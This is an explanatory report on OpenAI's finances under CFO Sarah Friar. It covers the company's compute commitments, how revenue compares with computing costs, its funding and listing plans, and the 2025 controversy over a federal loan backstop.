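# Sarah Friar of OpenAI on Paying for Computing Power, the Federal Backstop and the AI Bubble

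## Friar's job and what OpenAI has promised to buy

Sarah Friar is the chief financial officer (CFO) of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She grew up in Northern Ireland, took degrees at Oxford and Stanford, and worked at Goldman Sachs as a managing director in equity research, which analyses companies' shares. She ran the finances of the payments company Square from 2012 to 2018. She then led Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, as chief executive until 2024, and took it public in 2021. OpenAI hired her in June 2024 as its first CFO. Her job is to keep the accounts, raise money and tell investors what to expect, all of which depends on how OpenAI will pay for computing power.

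Friar's job has become more exposed since OpenAI began the process of going public, which CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026, in a passage that OODA Loop (2026) quotes, that spending on cloud computing had caused tension between Friar and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That tension is one reason to track which of them gave each number.

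### Gigawatts, run rates and commitments

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips, housed in data centres, that train AI models and then run them for customers. Companies usually measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that one gigawatt (GW) would run a city the size of San Francisco, and that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion or more. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), Friar wrote that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years before. According to Parekh, the company told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030.

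Friar's essay also gave OpenAI's annualised revenue, or "run rate", as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. An annualised figure scales up a recent stretch of sales, often a single month, to a full year. The $20 billion figure therefore means that OpenAI was taking in roughly $1.7 billion a month by the end of 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts actual revenue for the year at $13.07 billion. Both numbers can be right because sales grew quickly during the year.

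"Commitment" can refer to several kinds of agreement. Some commitments are signed contracts under which OpenAI must pay for capacity once the supplier delivers it. Others limit how much OpenAI may order but set no minimum. A letter of intent is weaker still, since it states only that two companies mean to reach a deal, and either can normally walk away. Friar wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's capital is "committed in tranches", meaning in instalments, as demand appears. If that accurately describes the contracts, OpenAI has some room to slow down, but how much depends on terms that it and its suppliers have mostly kept private.

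### The $1.4 trillion

The best-known total comes from Altman, who wrote on X on 6 November 2025 that OpenAI had "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", as The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay* reported. In the same post, he gave an expected run rate above $20 billion and rejected government guarantees for OpenAI's data centres. He did not itemise the commitments, so any breakdown is someone else's reconstruction.

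The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz added up the announced deals and reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. His largest item, $350 billion for Broadcom, is an estimate because the companies announced that deal in gigawatts. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, made a more recent tally of the cloud contracts, which 杨 (2026) reported in November in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The Oracle capacity in the table comes from Freedom Broker's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

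| Supplier | What OpenAI buys | Size | Length | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Data-centre capacity, 6 GW | About $300 billion | Five to eight years (Moerdler's range) | Contract |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud services | $250 billion | Five to eight years (Moerdler's range) | Contract |
| Nvidia | Computer systems built on its chips | At least 10 GW | Open; first gigawatt due in late 2026 | Letter of intent |
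| AMD | Chips | 6 GW | Several years, starting in 2026 | Supply agreement, with an option on AMD shares |
| Broadcom | Chips to OpenAI's own design | 10 GW, perhaps $350 billion | Seven years (Tunguz's estimate) | Term sheet, an outline of a deal |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity | $38 billion, later $138 billion | Eight years for the added $100 billion | Contract |
| CoreWeave | Rented AI chips | Up to $22.4 billion | Separate terms for each order | Contract with a ceiling and no guaranteed minimum |

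When Altman posted, the four cloud deals came to about $610 billion, or 44% of his $1.4 trillion total. They are the firmest part of it. The other three suppliers had promised a combined 26 GW without a public price. At Parekh's figure of $50 billion a gigawatt, that would add $1.3 trillion and bring the sum to about $1.9 trillion, well above Altman's total.

The most likely explanation is that the deals overlap. OpenAI already uses Nvidia's chips inside data centres run by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the same machine can be counted in both a chipmaker's gigawatts and a cloud company's dollars. Altman presumably subtracted some of this overlap, but his post does not show how.

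### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

The Nvidia deal has changed most, and people often misread it, because the $100 billion in it was never a bill for OpenAI. The money was to flow the other way. Under the letter of intent that OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 September, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in steps, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems went into service. (Critics call this circular financing, since the supplier would be funding its own customer.)

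Nvidia itself soon cast doubt on the deal. In its quarterly report that November, the company told shareholders there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement (Newsio, 2025). Two weeks later its finance chief, Colette Kress, said at an investor conference that the two sides still had not completed one (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns (relayed in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told reporters in Taipei that the sum "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). That is a fair reading of the letter, although the two companies had made the plan sound firmer in September.

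Nvidia did eventually invest, but with less than a third of the money and half of the gigawatts originally planned. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, lists $30 billion from Nvidia within a $110 billion funding round, along with 3 GW of capacity for running models and 2 GW for training them.

A second arrangement followed in August 2026, for a very large campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the lenders wanted to rely on Nvidia's. Under the first proposal, Nvidia would have guaranteed $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the news, and within three weeks the figure was below $120 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. The signed guarantee is capped at $105 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio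 guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. It protects the value of the data centres and does not cover OpenAI's rent. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, adds that the first phase is 4.25 GW and that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

### The other suppliers by late 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would expand its $38 billion deal with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and use about 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon agreed at the same time to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but only $15 billion of that is unconditional. The remaining $35 billion depends on conditions that OpenAI did not specify in the announcement.

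AMD's agreement gives OpenAI an option to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. The option takes effect in stages, as OpenAI deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set levels. OpenAI has since also arranged to rent AMD chips from TensorWave, a cloud company, which will supply 457 megawatts (0.457 GW) over six years, according to Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

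Moerdler's November tally also put the Oracle contract at $300 billion and the Microsoft contract at $250 billion. He cautioned that under the cloud contracts, suppliers deliver capacity in batches and start charging as each site opens, so signing a $300 billion contract does not immediately create a $300 billion debt. Construction delays, cancellations and changes in hardware orders could all postpone or reduce the spending.

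### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, and up again

In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a much smaller total, telling them to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The Manila Times ran the Reuters story on the figure as *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Reuters got the number from one unnamed person, so it can't be attributed to Friar or Altman.

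The February figure is 57% below Altman's $1.4 trillion, but it covers a shorter period. His total covered eight years, to late 2033, while the February one stops at the end of 2030, about five years out. Spread evenly, the spending falls from $175 billion a year to $120 billion, a drop of 31%.

Even 31% is probably too much, because the spending is concentrated in later years, as data centres open. Tunguz's schedule has OpenAI paying $112 billion in 2028, $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030, which adds up to $580 billion of his $1.15 trillion. Moerdler, working from the disclosed contracts, gets $614 billion by 2030, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI could therefore keep every contract on Moerdler's list and still spend only about $600 billion by 2030. His total is so close to the February figure partly by luck, since his list includes the extra Amazon money,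 which OpenAI announced a week after that figure came out.

The two totals also measure different things. Altman added up what OpenAI had announced, including a letter of intent that never became the deal it described. The February number is a forecast of what the company will spend, so it can leave out a deal the company no longer expects and include purchases that nobody has announced yet. Some of the drop was surely real, given what happened to Nvidia's 10 GW, but it is impossible to work out how much without Altman's list.

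In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had roughly $600 billion in future commitments, which adds to the confusion because the February forecast was also $600 billion. The April figure counts everything the company had already agreed to pay, including some bills due after 2030. It is therefore closer to Altman's measure than to the February forecast, and the match between the two $600 billion figures doesn't confirm either one.

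By July 2026, the forecast had risen to about $750 billion through 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal, which cited one person with knowledge of the projections. Quartz (2026) attributed the rise to new cloud deals. An intermediate figure of $665 billion also circulated, and Parekh treats that as the earlier forecast. In September, the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. It showed about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% more than the February forecast.

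Stan warns that the categories may not match, since the February figure was for compute and the July one for computing power and infrastructure. The warning looks sound, because the $750 billion and $856 billion figures date from the same month. OpenAI had also begun to develop sites itself. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reported in July on the first data centre for which OpenAI is the lead developer, and one total might include such costs while the other does not. Partners will finance much of the building, so OpenAI will not have to pay the full $856 billion from its own cash.

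Still, $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year, close to the $175 billion a year in Altman's plan for $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI had seemed to retreat from the $1.4 trillion figure in February.

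## Whether revenue can pay for the computing power

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025. The plan it presented in July 2026 implies spending an average of about thirteen times that much a year on computing to 2030. Friar argues that the spending will itself produce the revenue. In November 2025 she said that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). On that view, OpenAI is choosing to run losses by building ahead of demand. She developed the argument in three essays for OpenAI's website in 2026.

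### The flywheel and how Friar would finance it

In January, Friar described a "flywheel" in which compute lets researchers train stronger models, stronger models make better products, those products attract more users, and the users' money buys more compute. She also wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster between 2023 and 2025 with more capacity. Her argument depends heavily on that claim. Data centres take years to plan and build, so if capacity limits sales, a company that waits for the revenue before it orders will always have too little capacity.

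Friar's second essay, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), came out on 31 July and adds falling costs to her argument. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Friar expects lower prices to widen the market, because customers will use the models for jobs that were not worth the money before. OpenAI's engineers also used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve the software that runs its products, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. But at the lower price, OpenAI has to sell five times as much of Luna to bring in the same revenue, and Friar gave no sales figures for it.

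By September the emphasis had moved to OpenAI's reach. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses. One investment in research supports every product they use, and OpenAI can earn revenue from advertising, subscriptions and usage charges. People on individual plans send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Friar also pointed to Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for running models. In tests on three public models, its peak output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the commercial systems it was compared with. If it performs nearly as well in everyday use, each gigawatt could serve more paying customers.

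Friar's financing plan aims to avoid fixed costs. In January she promised to keep the balance sheet "light" by partnering with the owners of data centres, and to write contracts that allow OpenAI to change suppliers and hardware. OpenAI would release its capital in instalments, as demand appeared. The July essay gives more detail on the tests for releasing it: growth in users, commitments from business customers, how heavily customers use the existing capacity, and technical and commercial milestones that help decide when a project advances. The essay also relaxes the January position on ownership. OpenAI can now "own, partner, or buy", and by then it had started to develop its own site.

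OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light because other companies take on the debt. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, made this point in a letter to Altman on 28 January. Citing the Financial Times, she wrote that almost $100 billion had been borrowed for OpenAI's data centres, most visibly by CoreWeave and Oracle. OpenAI does not owe that money, but the borrowers need the rent it has promised them to repay their debts. Friar's approach therefore protects OpenAI only to the extent that its contracts let it delay or leave.

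### Ten billion dollars a gigawatt

Friar's main evidence is that compute and revenue have grown together. These are the figures from her January essay, with the ratio worked out:

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

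By Parekh's figure, a gigawatt costs $50 billion or more to build. At $10 billion of revenue a year, covering the construction would take five years and leave nothing for electricity, staff or training new models, and by then many of the chips would be out of date.

OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so rent is the fairer comparison. Its Oracle contract works out at $50 billion a gigawatt over five to eight years, or roughly $6 billion to $10 billion a year. At that rate, rent would equal between 60% and 100% of the revenue from each gigawatt. The business can work at the lower end if OpenAI's other costs stay modest, but at the upper end each gigawatt would have to earn more than it has so far.

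The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks that computing power drives revenue. It comes from three yearly figures, and any two quantities that triple every year will keep a similarly steady ratio. Revenue may also drive computing power, because rising sales helped OpenAI raise money and order more capacity. OpenAI used some of the 1.9 GW to train models or run experiments, which bring in no money at the time. Friar did not say how much, so outsiders can't work out how much revenue a gigawatt brings in when it is used to serve customers.

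Using annualised revenue instead of actual revenue makes little difference to the ratio if capacity grew steadily during 2025. Actual revenue that year was $13.1 billion. If capacity rose steadily from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW, it averaged 1.25 GW, which again gives about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Dividing actual revenue by year-end capacity gives only about $7 billion, because much of that capacity was not available for the whole year.

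OpenAI's plans seem to assume that the ratio of revenue to computing power will last. In February 2026 it projected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). That is about $9.3 billion for each of the 30 GW it plans to have by then. Friar did not update the compute series in July or September, so the public cannot check whether 2026 has kept to the pattern.

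### Forecasts, and Warren's sum

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its revenue forecasts. The older figures below come from the internal projections that Warren and Smith relay. The 2026 and 2027 figures in the last column come from 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site The Information.

| Year | Forecast made in 2025 | Forecast made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
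| 2026 | $30 billion | $35 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | $105 billion |
| 2028 | $100 billion | No figure published |
| 2030 | $200 billion | Over $280 billion |

Warren used the older forecasts to test the $1.4 trillion. She credited OpenAI with $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the five years from 2029 to 2033. That makes $1.1 trillion, $300 billion less than the commitments. (Her letter goes on to ask what public support OpenAI would seek or accept.)

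Her calculation is very generous to OpenAI because it counts all revenue toward the commitments, leaving nothing for salaries, marketing or taxes. It also has revenue reaching $200 billion in 2029, a year ahead of the forecast.

In other ways the sum is too harsh. It leaves out revenue before 2028, although Warren's letter gives $90 billion for 2026 and 2027. It holds revenue flat after 2029, and it ignores new money from investors. The $1.4 trillion in commitments is probably too high as well, since it seems to include Nvidia's original 10 GW.

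Under the later forecast of $280 billion a year from 2030 to 2033, total revenue rises by $320 billion, slightly more than enough to close Warren's gap. Adding the $90 billion brings the total to about $1.51 trillion. OpenAI would then have about $110 billion over eight years, or $14 billion a year, for everything other than the commitments. That is little for a company of this size, and it depends on revenue growing more than twentyfold in five years.

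A total over eight years also doesn't show when OpenAI has to pay. Smith reports that OpenAI's 2025 projections showed an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 alone and no positive cash flow until 2029 or 2030. A sum that stops at 2030 is therefore more useful. If revenue climbs in a straight line from $105 billion in 2027 to $280 billion in 2030, it comes to about $805 billion for 2026 to 2030. In July, OpenAI forecast computing costs of $750 billion or $856 billion for those years, depending on what is included. So even if OpenAI meets its targets, computing would use up nearly all of its revenue through 2030, or slightly more than all of it, and investors and lenders would have to cover the remaining costs.

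### The April report

On 27 April 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets earlier in the year and its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, Friar had told other company leaders that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

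Altman and Friar replied in a joint email to Reuters, "This is ridiculous," and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". In the quoted reply, they deny a rift between them but do not address the missed targets.

The worry attributed to Friar is ordinary for a finance chief, and it fits her January essay, where she promised not to lock in "more of the future than the market has earned". The joint reply is harder to reconcile with that essay, because buying as much computing power as possible is a different policy from buying it only as demand appears, unless there is enough demand to use all the company can buy. Perhaps Friar believed demand was that strong.

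Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Estrada that the market's response was "an overreaction", and his colleagues rejected the idea that growth was weakening. Rittenhouse Research complained that the Journal had not considered OpenAI's newest model and its updated coding tool, Codex.

### Results since the spring

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), which relays reports by The Wall Street Journal and CNBC. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded, took in $11.5 billion. Its quarterly revenue had never before exceeded OpenAI's, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Anthropic also made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses widened sharply.

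Growth then picked up, much as Ives had expected. On 19 August Friar presented slides to staff showing a 35% rise in annualised revenue since the end of June. At a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, she said that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. OpenAI told prospective investors that its run rate had risen 77% over the third quarter. By 杨's account, actual revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second. Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same pace, to nearly $17 billion.

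OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not strictly comparable. In August the press widely reported a run rate of $68 billion for OpenAI, but in October the Financial Times put it at just under $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) explained that the higher figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to match the way Anthropic reports its own revenue. The lower figure therefore did not mean that OpenAI had lost sales. Part of Anthropic's lead may come from accounting, though the published numbers do not show how much.

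OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20% below the company's internal target. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. This can only be part of the reason, since the model came out in November and revenue had been flat since the end of September.

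If the sources are right about GPT-6.2, revenue does seem to follow the quality of the models, or at least what customers think of it, as Friar's flywheel assumes. But the episode weakens the flywheel's link between compute and better models, because buying more compute did not guarantee a model that customers liked. OpenAI replied that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter on an annualised basis and that advertising was growing quickly. Advertising has reached an annualised $3 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, which is still only about 6% of the total.

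OpenAI's spending has exceeded its plan by more than its revenue has. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it first forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is cash spent minus cash received, not counting new money from investors. With $35 billion of revenue, that implies spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026, less than half of it covered by customers. In the third quarter alone, OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, while Anthropic lost $567 million.

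The 2027 figure also depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. If the run rate started at $50 billion and rose by the same amount each month, it would have to reach about $160 billion by the end of 2027. If revenue came to $75 billion and OpenAI did not cut its spending, it would burn about $70 billion in cash.

OpenAI can survive a year like that. 박 reports that it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. Later years will be harder, since Tunguz's schedule of the announced deals shows $112 billion of payments in 2028 and more in both 2029 and 2030.

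OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the pressure in a memo on 3 December. He told staff that near-term revenue would be the company's "north star", ahead of user numbers, and that teams should plan six months ahead instead of two years, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Friar can't plan that way because OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, as she wrote in January.

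### Investors' money and the stock market listing

Until revenue covers the cost of computing power, investors have to make up the difference. In March 2026 they committed $122 billion in a round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion and appears to include the $110 billion announced in February. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the money would let OpenAI "invest at the scale needed". Some of it might not arrive, because Amazon's share came with conditions.

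The next round has been much harder. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). By early December it had secured about $11 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The lower valuation is still nearly 50% higher than the one in March, so investors may be objecting to the price more than to the company. But even the full $20 billion would cover only about six months of OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2027.

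Selling shares to the public is the obvious way to raise more money, and Friar's statements about it have changed as OpenAI's bills have grown. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that she had said OpenAI was not yet working toward a listing. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for one. At the staff meeting on 19 August, Friar said that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the listing "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the money raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility over the timing.

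Altman ruled out the "sooner" about three weeks later, telling Fortune on 11 September that it would be "ill-advised" to go public while concern about AI safety was so high, and that the date was "not 2026". Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). By 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price, so public investors will evidently pay for an AI company with smaller losses than OpenAI's. According to Faisal, OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027. Its prospectus will have to give audited revenue instead of run rates.

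## The federal backstop remark and its withdrawal

On Wednesday 5 November 2025, at The Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference, Friar suggested that the US government might agree to cover lenders' losses on AI chips, which would lead them to charge less. She withdrew the suggestion that night, and the next day Altman rejected government guarantees for OpenAI's data centres. Critics have doubted the withdrawal since, partly because OpenAI had asked the White House for several kinds of public money nine days before she spoke.

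### The exchange

The Journal's Sarah Krouse interviewed Friar on stage. According to Tom's Hardware, Friar said that OpenAI wanted to keep its lead in both models and hardware, which meant buying the latest chips before its competitors. They then discussed how OpenAI would finance the chips. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World has a transcript of this part in its post *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government "backstop"*.

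Friar said that OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and maybe government. Krouse asked whether she meant a federal subsidy. Friar replied that she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would make borrowing cheaper and increase the loan to value, the share of an asset's value that the owner can borrow. Krouse asked if that was a federal backstop for chip investment. "Exactly," Friar said, adding that the government had understood that AI was "almost a national strategic asset". She also mentioned competition with China.

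Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was talking to the White House about formalising such a backstop. Friar said only that the White House regularly asked for OpenAI's expert view of the sector. When Krouse asked if anything tangible was in the works, Friar said there was "nothing to announce" and nothing going on at the time.

That night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word had "muddied the point", a phrase Warren quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Friar said she had meant that the private sector and government both had to help build industrial capacity. Her post reads more like a change of position than a clarification, because "backstop" was her own word and she had gone on to explain accurately what a guarantee does to a loan.

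Altman's post on 6 November, quoted in CIOL (2025), was firmer. He said that OpenAI did not "have or want" government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote. But he thought governments could build and own computing power themselves and keep the gains from it. They might also have to act as insurer of last resort in a catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building semiconductor factories in the United States.

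### What a guarantee does to a loan

Suppose a company wants to buy $10 billion of AI chips. Chips lose value quickly, so a bank that might have to seize and sell them will lend much less than $10 billion and charge a high interest rate. If the government promises to repay the bank after a default, the bank can lend more against the same chips, at a rate closer to what the government itself pays.

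| | Without a guarantee | With a government guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Loan to value | 60% | 85% |
| Company's own money | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Interest rate | 10% | 5% |
| Interest in the first year | $600 million | $425 million |
| *If the company defaults early and the chips sell for $4 billion:* | | |
| Company loses | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
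| Bank loses | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayer loses | Nothing | $4.5 billion |

With the guarantee, the company borrows $2.5 billion more but pays $175 million less interest in the first year. The chips lose $6 billion in value either way. The guarantee changes only who bears the loss, and the company and the bank both do better at the taxpayer's expense. A company with less of its own money at stake may also take bigger risks.

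A government can charge a fee for taking on this risk, though Friar did not mention one. At 2% of the loan, the fee would bring in $170 million a year and use up nearly all of the saving on interest. It would cover the taxpayer's losses as long as fewer than about 4% of such loans defaulted each year. A guarantee is a subsidy only when the fee is too low for the risk.

### Which chips, and whose?

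The most natural reading of Friar's answer is that she wanted help with OpenAI's own chip purchases. Krouse was asking about OpenAI's finances, and Friar had been explaining why the company needed the latest hardware. A finance chief would also say "We're looking for" when describing her own company's search for money.

After "Exactly", she spoke of a strategic asset, of China, and of growing America's AI "ecosystem" as fast as possible, which suggests she was proposing support for the whole industry. This reading is compatible with the narrower one, since a guarantee open to every AI company would also cover OpenAI. Much of the help might go to the suppliers that borrow on OpenAI's behalf, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and cheaper loans for them could lower OpenAI's rent.

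Her answer is much harder to read as a proposal for chip factories. She did not mention factories or manufacturing in the exchange, and her lead-in was about buying chips. Krouse's phrase "chip investment" could include factories, though, and Friar mentioned industrial capacity in her correction that night.

Altman's post does not settle what Friar meant. He wrote that chip factories were "the one area where we have discussed loan guarantees", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. He was describing which talks had taken place, and Friar had also said that nothing was under way, so his statement can be true even if she was thinking of OpenAI's own chips.

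### The letter of 27 October

OpenAI had already put its requests to the government in an eleven-page letter from Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). Much of the letter is about electricity. Lehane wrote that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. He wanted a national target of adding 100 GW a year, and public money to help reach it.

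One of Lehane's requests would have directly helped OpenAI's data centres. He asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC), then a 35% tax credit for investment in making semiconductors, to cover the semiconductor supply chain, grid components, AI servers and AI data centres. He argued that this would lower the cost of capital and draw in private money, which is close to Friar's argument for a guarantee.

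Lehane put OpenAI's planned US sites at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that qualified, a 35% credit would be worth about $140 billion to the sites' owners. Lehane did not specify which costs should count, and the true figure would probably be lower. Still, the Treasury would pay the credit whether or not a project succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs it money only after a default.

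Lehane separately requested loan guarantees for manufacturers. He asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand production of materials such as copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths, and of grid equipment such as transformers and cables. The money could come at first from the Energy Department's loan office and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance industry for national security. He did not include data centres in this part of the letter.

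Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, and Lehane's letter had not asked for any, so some of the press coverage went too far in treating the letter as a flat contradiction of Altman's denial. Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy* reports a second post in which Altman made much the same point, that supporting American supply chains is different from guaranteeing OpenAI's debts.

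Altman's first post said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories, but in the letter Lehane had also proposed them for metals and grid equipment. Perhaps Altman was thinking only of conversations with officials.

An earlier letter is more awkward for OpenAI because, according to Warren, Lehane asked in March 2025 for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies "building AI infrastructure". A government loan puts taxpayers at risk much as a guarantee does. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* fairly describes OpenAI as turning down federal guarantees for itself while lobbying for wider subsidies to the industry.

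### The response in Washington

David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", though the administration did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power. He argued that the country had at least five major developers of leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good reason not to rescue a company that has lost to its rivals, but it is less reassuring if lenders pull back from the whole industry and several companies fail together.

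Other officials also said that the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). They spoke anonymously, so the statement did not bind anyone.

On 18 November Warren wrote to Sacks and Kratsios seeking a commitment. She asked what aid they planned for AI companies and whether anyone in the White House had met OpenAI about a backstop. She suspected that OpenAI was tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that Washington would have to rescue it. She also wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that "could prop up" its data centres. That overstates Lehane's request, although cheaper transformers and cables would help anyone building a data centre.

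The White House did not reply, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). In January Warren wrote to Altman, in the same letter in which she questioned OpenAI's revenue forecasts. She pointed out that he had refused a backstop for OpenAI but had not rejected industry-wide loans and guarantees, from which OpenAI would benefit. She asked whether the company stood by its October letter, whether the tax credit should cover chip purchases, and whether OpenAI would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She requested an answer by 13 February 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

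Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but objected that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors took the profits. In June 2026, Trump addressed that problem by speaking favourably of the government owning part of the AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Shares would give the public some return if the companies did well, which a guarantee without a fee would not.

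Opposition to a bailout has grown on both the left and the right. In October 2026, progressive House members urged Congress to reject one (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, 2026). A fellow of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants lawmakers to prepare to refuse one before any crash (Sherer, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*). On the right, Horowitz compared the government's direction with the bank rescues of 2008 and warned of another bailout in 2027 (*The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, 2026).

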